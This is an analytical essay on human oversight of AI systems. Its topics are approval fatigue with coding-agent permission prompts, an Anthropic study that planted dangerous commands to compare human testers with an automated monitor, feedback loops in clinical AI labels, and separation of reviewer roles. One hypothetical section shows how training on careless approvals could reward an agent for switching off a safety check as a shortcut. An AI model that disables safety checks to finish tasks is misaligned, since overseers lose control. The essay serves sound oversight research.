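A programmer can read an edit after the agent makes it, but a command can delete files or send data elsewhere as soon as it runs, so the main human check on commands is often a permission prompt. Claude Code traditionally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

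By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99 of every 100 were harmless. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can notice a misunderstanding when they read a plan, but it may not show in a single command.

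Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of file changes. The command "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. That study examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough.

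People approve bad commands for at least two reasons. They may be tired, or they may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. Even an alert programmer who reads "python3 setup.py" carefully may not know what the script will do.

Developers approve some agent actions without deciding on each one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

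Developers who review code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving their agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than people who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because they had grown used to the risk. Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

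### The planted command

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

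Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue well, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts. The check is a separate AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall during long sessions. The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often the check and the testers disagreed.

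| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. These numbers are small, but the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers after the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

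The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Each session contained only one dangerous command, and rare problems are easy to miss, as the Tempe investigation noted.

People can do much better when problems are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to approve or block each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. They blocked those seven 60% of the time. But the actions came with plain-language descriptions, and the session was short. Some of the seven were also fairly harmless,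 which makes the two studies hard to compare directly. For example, 88% of the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why many customers would now get auto mode by default, which lets Claude work for longer without interruption. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue was real and that the check was better than constant prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

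Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### If approvals became training data

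Suppose a company stored every answer to a permission prompt and trained its agent to prefer the kinds of command that users approve. Anthropic does not say in its study that it does this. In this hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. Users reject 3% of all prompts, as in Claude Code, and catch about 14% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
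|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Harmless commands | 9,614 | 286 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The company would store 86 of the 100 dangerous commands as examples of good behaviour. Only about 5% of the rejected commands would be dangerous, so the agent would learn more from rejections about what users find unhelpful than about what could harm them.

The labels would still contain some information about danger, because users reject 14% of the dangerous commands and only 3% of the harmless ones. If an approval adds 1 point and a rejection subtracts 1, a dangerous command averages 0.72 and a harmless one 0.94. An agent that could finish a task equally well with either would learn to choose the harmless command.

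But the dangerous command is often a shortcut. An agent that cannot get past a safety check might finish sooner by switching the check off. If finishing the task earns another point, the shortcut raises the agent's expected score whenever it increases the chance of finishing by more than 22 percentage points. Late in a session, when users catch only 5% of dangerous commands, the average score for those commands rises to 0.90. The required increase then falls to about 4 points, assuming that users reject harmless commands as often as before.

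These figures depend mostly on the share of dangerous commands people catch. If real programmers caught 60% of them, the company would store 40 dangerous commands as approved instead of 86. The number of dangerous commands matters less. With 10 in every 10,000 prompts, users would catch one or two, and the company would store the other eight or nine as approved.

Other stored approvals would have the same gaps, so they could not serve as a test. Anthropic's engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they tested the automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. They took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The check missed 17% of them. The test could not include dangerous actions that no one had noticed, so nobody knows how the check would do on those.

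### An agent that asks less often

At least one coding agent learns from approvals, but only to decide when to ask for permission. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a research prototype that scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its relevance to security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The prototype updates its scoring after every decision. Five approvals for one file make it less likely to ask about that file again, and three refusals make it more cautious.

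In the researchers' test, an approval rate of 90% or more also led Hedwig to infer that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so many would probably reach that threshold, whether they trusted the agent or had just stopped reading the prompts. A tired developer would then get fewer chances to catch a mistake.

However, an agent that stops asking about harmless actions may help people notice the dangerous ones, because Anthropic's testers were most alert when they had seen few prompts. If the agent cuts 100 prompts to 10 and the one dangerous command is among those 10, the developer is more likely to catch it. But an agent that learns from careless approvals may also stop asking about dangerous actions.

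Hedwig has some protection against this. Developers can set fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, that repeated approvals cannot loosen. Hedwig also takes into account how carefully a developer reviews changes. In a test with 11 operations, it asked six times after a simulated history of cautious decisions and still asked four times after a permissive one. But the researchers invented both histories, and neither represented a developer who had become tired.

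Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, on its own, count as evidence that someone wants the system to decide for them. One of their interviewees often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Yan found a similar gap between what people choose in advance and what they do later. A group of 35 participants could set rules for four kinds of action, and in 114 of 140 cases they told the assistant to ask first. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions it asked about. A system that learned only from those approvals might conclude that the participants wanted fewer questions, even though most of their rules told it to ask first.

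Interruptions may be a better sign than approvals of what an experienced user wants. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A user may approve an action just to clear the prompt, but one who interrupts a task has at least noticed something.

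Even a system that does not train on approvals can treat them as covering more than the user agreed to. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated check had allowed and found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

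## Clinicians whose corrections retrain the model that advises them

A hospital can collect training data from its clinicians while they work, much as Cursor does from programmers. A model reads a scan and suggests a diagnosis, a clinician accepts or corrects it, and the result goes into the patient's record. Developers then use the record as a label for training the next version.

The clinician has usually seen the model's answer before deciding. If they accept a mistake, the developers receive it as a human diagnosis, though the clinician may not have agreed with it. *SURF* (2020), which simulates people correcting an email classifier, counts users who are too busy to respond as agreeing with the software.

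### How a wrong suggestion becomes a label

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and clinicians correct 40 of these errors but accept the other 60, along with all the right answers. Then 6% of the new labels are wrong, and every wrong label matches the model's original answer.

This might still be a fairly good dataset. If clinicians working alone would have got 80 cases wrong, the model has reduced the number of errors. But the clinicians' own errors would not all have favoured the model, whereas these do, which distorts any test that uses the labels:

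| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 90% | 96% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 94% |

A hospital that used these labels to choose between the two would keep the worse one.

As with the driving faults, clinicians' random lapses would do less lasting damage than a blind spot they share with the model. If all 60 errors involve, say, a faint fracture that clinicians also tend to overlook, the next version could learn all 60. Its true accuracy would be 94%, but its measured accuracy would be 100% if clinicians accepted the same errors again.

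### A simulation with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a more extreme version of this loop. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019.

In one scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor trusts it and switches to palliative care, which relieves suffering but doesn't try to cure the illness, and the patient dies. The record then makes the wrong prediction look correct. The record does reveal the opposite error, because a patient whom the model wrongly expects to live gets treatment and dies anyway.

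The simulation worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a model and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged a fixed share of survivors, usually 20%.
2. They ran it on a new batch of patients. Whenever it flagged someone who had really survived, they changed the label to "died" with a probability that represented the clinicians' trust in the model.
3. They retrained the model on the altered labels, reset its threshold and repeated the process.

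About 10% of the patients died, so a batch of 1,000 would contain roughly 100 deaths and 900 survivors. The model would wrongly flag 180 of the survivors. If clinicians always followed it, the labels would show 280 deaths, 180 of them false. If clinicians followed it half the time, the labels would show 190 deaths, 90 of them false.

When clinicians trusted the model completely, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged kept rising with each update. Lower trust slowed the rise. In one test, the model's AUC hardly changed while its false alarms increased. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can keep patients in the same order and still flag many more of them, so a hospital that tracked only AUC could miss the problem.

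In another simulation, clinicians trusted the model less as its false alarms increased. This helped with one type of model but not another. The simulated clinicians judged both models on the original training data, where the second model's false alarms became rarer, so they trusted it more.

### Which design choices slow the damage

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), trained models on records from 1996 to 1998 and updated them every year until 2019. In most tests, every false alarm became a false label.

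A stricter threshold, which cut the initial false alarm rate from 19% to 9%, gave better results on average after 2002. Large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model when the false alarm rate was 20%, because they were better at fitting the false labels. Without the loop, a large network eventually did better than the simple model. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developers kept all the old data, but considerably more if they discarded it.

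In another comparison, one model had a false alarm rate of 20%, and simulated people corrected half of its errors. A second model had a rate of 10% and no corrections. Both began with about the same number of false labels, but the corrected model deteriorated less. The simulated people corrected errors at random, including some the model was confident about, whereas the second model's stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. Real clinicians probably do not correct at random, so the errors they leave behind may be more alike and do more harm.

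Adam and colleagues describe both studies as worst-case analyses. Few doctors would withdraw treatment from every patient a model flagged, and some of those patients would survive without it. The simulations show how the feedback loop could work but not how fast it runs in a hospital.

They also leave out the effect of correct predictions, which can spoil labels too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A warning may lead to extra care that keeps the patient at home, and the record then makes the warning look like a false alarm. Liley, Emerson and colleagues argue in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021) that updating a risk score on such data can make its estimates inaccurate.

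The effect can spread to other models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai study in which retraining sometimes worsened performance. It adds that a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also prevents some deaths, which changes the data for any later model that predicts death.

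### What real records show

Hospital records contain clinicians' suspicions as well as facts about patients. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations. The models in that research used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet they came close to published results for models with the full record.

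The same paper reports on an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about patients who may have sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from clinicians who already suspected it.

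This is good evidence that a model can learn from clinicians' reactions, but not that the model's own warnings cause those reactions, which is the other half of the loop. To test that, researchers would have to follow a deployed model through several rounds of retraining and check its labels independently.

### How often readers adopt a wrong answer

Experiments with radiologists give a better idea of how often a model's error could become a label. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

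| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a model made errors in 10% of cases, and radiologists rated about 80%, 75% or 55% of those cases wrongly, about 8.0%, 7.5% or 5.5% of all labels would be false. These are upper estimates, because some of the wrong ratings may have differed from the model's suggestion.

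The radiologists never read the 12 images without a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many they would have misjudged anyway. Diagnostic Imaging also reports this limitation. The AI was fictitious, and its 30% error rate in the main set does not represent a particular product.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared the same readers with and without AI in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) on those 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

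The AI's false alarms had no such effect. Among healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. So they may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain part of the fall in sensitivity. The study also deliberately included many AI errors, so the overall effect in ordinary screening would be smaller.

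Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task and the reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a Milan study in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

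Hospitals may still have good reason to use AI to read scans. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. But even a system that improves care overall can put its remaining errors into the labels.

### Training on overrides

Some developers want to use clinicians' disagreements as a learning signal. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for chronic illnesses, where the same clinicians make many similar decisions and can later see how patients fared.

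In one hypothetical case, a model recommends a heart-failure drug to three clinicians. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a specialist instead. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the first clinician's decision is good evidence of whether the drug is suitable.

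Counting overrides can also remove good advice. If 35 of 50 doctors reject the drug because they are unsure how to use it, the model may learn to stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues would therefore estimate each clinician's capability, κ, and use it to decide how much their choice reveals:

P(override) = σ(β(κ) · [R(alternative) − R(recommendation)]).

R is the true value of each option, σ converts the result to a probability, and β rises with the clinician's capability. If the alternative is better by 1 point, a clinician with a β of 2 chooses it 88% of the time. One with a β of 0.2 chooses it only 55% of the time, so their choice is weak evidence of which option is better.

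Singh and colleagues have not yet published results for the method. It may not solve the problem of wrong suggestions, because the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggested rating. Giving their choices extra weight would also give those errors extra weight.

### Recording the first judgement

Adam and colleagues recommended in 2022 that hospitals record a clinician's diagnosis before and after showing the model's prediction. They suggested doing this for a random sample of patients, since doing it for everyone would disrupt clinicians' work. The difference between the two diagnoses would show how much the model influences clinicians, and developers could exclude labels from cases where the model's predictions seemed unreliable.

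In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tried a similar procedure with 51 Hungarian high-school students, who judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. In one session, the students answered, saw the suggestion of a deliberately imperfect model, and could then change their answers.

The model had been trained on a public dataset. According to that dataset's labels, seeing the AI's suggestion turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 125. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who had not seen the labels or the suggestions, considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify. Those 23 images accounted for 90 of the net gain of 125. Judged by the panel's diagnoses, 61 answers on the other 27 images improved and 40 got worse.

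The AI seemed more helpful when the researchers judged it by labels from its training dataset than when they judged it by the panel's diagnoses. However, the panel members often disagreed about the exact grade, so their diagnoses are not clearly closer to the truth than the labels. The participants were also teenagers, who may rely on AI more or less than doctors do.

Training only on first judgements would discard some good corrections. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing the AI's output. Some said it drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. Developers would do better to keep both judgements and investigate the cases where they differ.

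### If clinicians lose the skill to judge alone

A first judgement is a useful check only if clinicians can still make a good one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and after that introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

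The researchers suspect that doctors became less attentive without the AI. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

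The AI-assisted detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before it was introduced. The doctors' skills may have declined more than AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes work by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even without AI, while the others did not change. The study team included developers of the AI system, so an independent replication would be valuable. The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

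### Labels from biopsies and outcomes

Developers could instead use software to look for false labels, but Adam and colleagues found this difficult. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods they tested found the false labels better than chance. With the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to discard every new case the model had flagged, which also removes most new examples of the patients the model is supposed to recognise.

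A biopsy provides a more independent label because a model's suggestion cannot change whether a tissue sample contains cancer. Taib and colleagues used laboratory results or three years of follow-up to decide which of their readers' answers were right.

However, the suggestion can affect who gets a biopsy. Suppose an AI misses the cancers of 100 women. At the median rates in that experiment, readers would call back 71 of them without AI but only 39 with it. With AI, 32 more women would therefore go without a biopsy, and their records would list them as healthy until the cancer became apparent. A developer who trained only on biopsy results would never see these cases, although an independent second reading of some apparently normal scans could find a few of them earlier.

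Following up with patients can reveal more errors, but it takes years, during which the hospital may retrain the model several times. Follow-up also works best when the model's advice cannot affect the outcome. Three years without cancer is good evidence that a mammogram was normal, but a death in intensive care does not prove that a prediction of death was right if the prediction led doctors to stop treatment.

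## Ways to separate the roles, and what each costs

A biopsy gives a hospital a label that no model's suggestion can change. Where no such measurement exists, an organisation can still gain some independence by dividing the work between people, as accountants and auditors divide financial work.

### Separation of duties

A clerk who both approves invoices and keeps the accounts can pay an invented supplier and record the payment as genuine. Separation of duties gives these jobs to different people, so the fraud needs an accomplice. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, advises managers at federal agencies to consider separating the authority to approve transactions, the custody of assets and the accounting.

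GAO applies the same idea to computer systems. No individual should control every critical stage of a process, so an agency may have different people design, test and introduce a new system. Changes to an existing system also need authorisation, documentation, testing and independent review.

This applies well to AI, because using a takeover to retrain a driving model in effect changes the software. An overseer who decides when to take over, labels the takeover and then approves the new model controls every critical stage of that change.

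The comparison with financial controls is weaker for honest mistakes. GAO warns that employees can defeat the separation by colluding, but two raters who both prefer confident answers can approve the same error without colluding. Auditors can also check financial records by counting the cash, and there is no equivalent check for which of two chatbot answers is better.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a related conflict between two roles. Some people provide input that a process needs in order to continue, while an overseer stands outside the process and steps in when something goes wrong. One person can do both, but the first role may leave them without the critical distance that the second requires.

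### The case for keeping the roles together

The person who took over knows why. Suppose a safety driver brakes because she sees a child's feet under a parked van. If the car's cameras missed the feet, someone reviewing the recording may conclude that she braked for nothing and label the car's behaviour as correct. In the experiment by Kendall and colleagues, the "undo" command worked because the safety driver could tell a bad attempt from an interruption by another motorist.

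An overseer's corrections also come from situations the model itself gets into. A separate demonstrator would have to guess those situations or wait for recordings of them. In the *AutoIntervene* comparison, targeted takeovers improved robots more than extra demonstrations did.

Using one person for both roles is also cheaper and faster than using two. The towel-folding robot described by Gu and colleagues updates its model after every five confirmed successes, which would be impractical if a reviewer took a day to confirm each success.

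These are good reasons to train on the overseer's takeovers and to ask why the overseer took over. They are much weaker reasons to let the overseer alone decide which takeovers enter the training data, and they do not support having the same person judge the finished model. A developer can therefore keep most of the benefit while assigning some of the work to other people.

### How much a second reviewer adds

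If one reviewer misses 30% of faults, how many get past two? The answer depends on whether they miss the same ones. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

With independent misses, this is 0.3², or 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. For 1,000 faults:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that get past one reviewer | Faults that get past both | Extra faults the second reviewer finds |
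|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 195 | 105 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The second reviewer costs as much as the first, who finds 700 faults. At a correlation of 0.5, each fault the second reviewer adds costs almost seven times as much as each fault the first finds.

Shared instructions are one cause of correlated misses. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 faults involve a road sign that reviewers are told to ignore, and that each reviewer misses one in eight of the other 800 at random. One reviewer again misses 300, and adding a second with the same instructions reduces this only to about 213. If the company instead corrects the instructions and keeps one reviewer, who now misses one in eight of all the faults, only 125 get through. Correcting the instructions also costs far less than adding a reviewer.

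Recruitment can have a similar effect. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Choosing and guiding raters this way makes sense if their job is to apply the researchers' preferences on a larger scale, but it makes them less likely to notice what the researchers overlooked.

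A low correlation between two reviewers' misses does not guarantee that the second reviewer is useful. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the human testers' misses had a correlation of only about 0.09 with those of the automated check, but the testers still added little because they missed 86% of the commands.

A developer can measure how correlated two reviewers' errors are by giving both the same work with known faults and counting how many faults both miss. This is harder for questions of taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. When reviewers disagree in this way, neither has missed anything. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have a real preference before combining their answers.

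### Five designs

Some methods from earlier sections separate signals instead of people: Q-OIL keeps its bonus for corrections out of its estimate of the task's value, safe interruptibility prevents interventions from affecting what the agent learns, and a hospital can record a clinician's reading before showing them the model's suggestion. The designs below change who does the work, or when and how they do it.

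| Design | What it mainly blocks | What can still get through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people for safety and labelling | Distraction, and pressure to time takeovers for the data | Faults the overseer lets pass | In use, but its effect on training data is unknown |
| Review before training | Rule-breaking and misleading takeovers | Faults in the rules | Tested on chatbot ratings, not on takeovers |
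| Held-out overseers | A model that suits only the people who trained it | Blind spots that both groups share | Tested in 2022 |
| Rotation, breaks and planted items | Lapses from fatigue | Mistakes people make when rested | In use, with little evidence about the resulting model |
| Automated first checks | Lapses from fatigue and overload | Faults the software misses | Tested on coding agents' commands |

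### Different people for safety and labelling

In this design, the overseer only watches the system and intervenes. Someone else decides what each takeover means, either on the spot, as in the two-person crews that Uber restored after the Tempe crash, or later from a recording. The overseer doesn't have to look away to label an event. As long as managers don't judge overseers on the recordings, they also have less reason to wait for a more informative moment before taking over, as Tesla's test drivers did.

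The staff time needed depends on when the labelling happens. Take a fleet that covers 80,000 miles a week and needs a takeover every 13 miles, as in the earlier example based on Uber. At an average of 25 mph, putting a second person in every car would take 3,200 staff hours a week. If office staff instead spent two minutes labelling the recording of each takeover, they would need about 205 hours. But they could not warn the driver of a hazard or object when the driver picked up a phone.

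Neither arrangement helps with a fault that the overseer ignored, unless the second person noticed it. A labeller who works only from takeovers never sees such a fault. The labeller also lacks the driver's knowledge of what happened, so the driver should briefly record the reason for each takeover once the car has stopped or the shift has ended.

The NTSB examined how a second operator affects safety, but not whether dividing the jobs also produces better training data. It plausibly does, but to find out, a company would have to train two models, one on data from each kind of crew.

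### Review against written rules

A developer can let the overseer supply takeovers but keep them out of the training data until another person has reviewed them. For a self-driving car, the procedure might be:

1. The car saves the takeover and the 30 seconds before it, and the driver gives a reason.
2. A reviewer compares the recording with written rules, such as the speed limit and the requirement to stop at a red light.
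3. The reviewer marks where the car's mistake began and decides whether the driver's response is a good example, useful only for diagnosis, or unusable.
4. The reviewer checks a sample of driving without takeovers.
5. Developers train a new model on the accepted material and test it before release.

A driver who habitually speeds would then no longer teach the car to speed, and a late takeover would no longer put the mistake in the wrong place. Work in robotics supports the last step. Gao and colleagues state that newly trained models need validation before release, and they treat release as separate from switching a model on in a robot.

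Annotators' reasons can be useful even if the model never learns from them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators chose between two AI-written reports at a time and had to write down the main reason for each choice. The researchers used these reasons only for auditing and quality control.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) partially tests written rules. The researchers had an automated labeller use a set of rules to rejudge the answers in a public dataset of human preferences about safe chatbot answers. Reward models trained on the new labels usually did better on safety tests than those trained on the original human labels. This suggests that rules can improve on raters' unaided choices, at least where the rules and the tests have similar aims. The result is weak evidence about takeovers,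 where the reviewer also has to work out when the mistake began.

Driving without takeovers is the hardest material to review because there is so much of it. In the fleet example, operators miss about 60 mistakes in 80,000 miles, so a reviewer who watches a random 800 miles would find fewer than one on average. Suppose a camera flags the operator as distracted during 2,000 of the 80,000 miles, and half of the missed mistakes happen then. A reviewer who watches 800 of the flagged miles would find about 12 mistakes. The other half would happen while the operator appeared to be watching, and would include habits such as speeding.

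Review also takes time, so Cursor would have to slow its five-hour training loop or review only a small sample. A reviewer who discards every doubtful takeover can also create a new bias, as in the earlier example where developers deleted the dead ends and made a bad route look good.

The labelling rules themselves may be bad. Some of Tesla's labellers say they were following instructions when they ignored "No Turn on Red" signs. If so, a reviewer who checked their work against those instructions would have approved it. Somebody outside the labelling team should compare the rules with traffic law.

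### Held-out overseers

A held-out overseer checks the model but never supplies judgments for its training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tried this with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples, compared answers and carried out the main evaluations. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers, without giving them the first group's screening test, and used none of their work for training.

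The held-out group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on. OpenAI concluded that InstructGPT had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

To test the reward model further, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained on the choices of four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the held-out group. The small gap is good evidence that the reward was not built around a few individuals' quirks, but the test could not reveal a weakness that all five groups shared.

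Labellers who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for labellers in the held-out group. If screening had given the first group an unusual shared outlook, we would expect its members to agree more often than the held-out labellers did. Neither rate measures how often the labellers were right.

OpenAI also tested the model on prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training. It had labellers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Changing the priorities in this way can reveal faults that the training instructions told people to overlook, even if the same people do the checking.

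Held-out judges do not protect against an error that fools most people. Wen and colleagues' judges had supplied none of the training ratings, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. Long use of a system can also weaken a judge's independence. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have changed how the clinician recognises danger. Even if this clinician had never labelled anything for the developer, they would tend to miss what the system misses.

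The main cost is that the developer has to pay for judgments it cannot train on. Those judgments can also become less independent, without the developer noticing, if it uses them to choose between models. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, and the panel's score for each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 2.8 points better than average through luck alone. If the company keeps choosing versions this way, it will also favour those that score well because the panel misses their faults, even though it never trains on the ratings. It would need a fresh panel for the final decision.

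Developers now combine several kinds of final check. For example, OpenAI uses automated tests, expert testers and trials with users, and Cursor uses a benchmark. Researchers also still use separate human panels. *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on software that evaluates AI agents, divided six annotators with relevant experience into two independent panels of three to measure agreement within each panel.

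A developer can also bring in evaluators from another organisation. They would not depend on the developer's managers for promotion, but they might still depend on the developer for access to its models. If the same evaluators worked with several developers, anything their methods missed could go unnoticed at all of them.

### Rotation, breaks and planted test items

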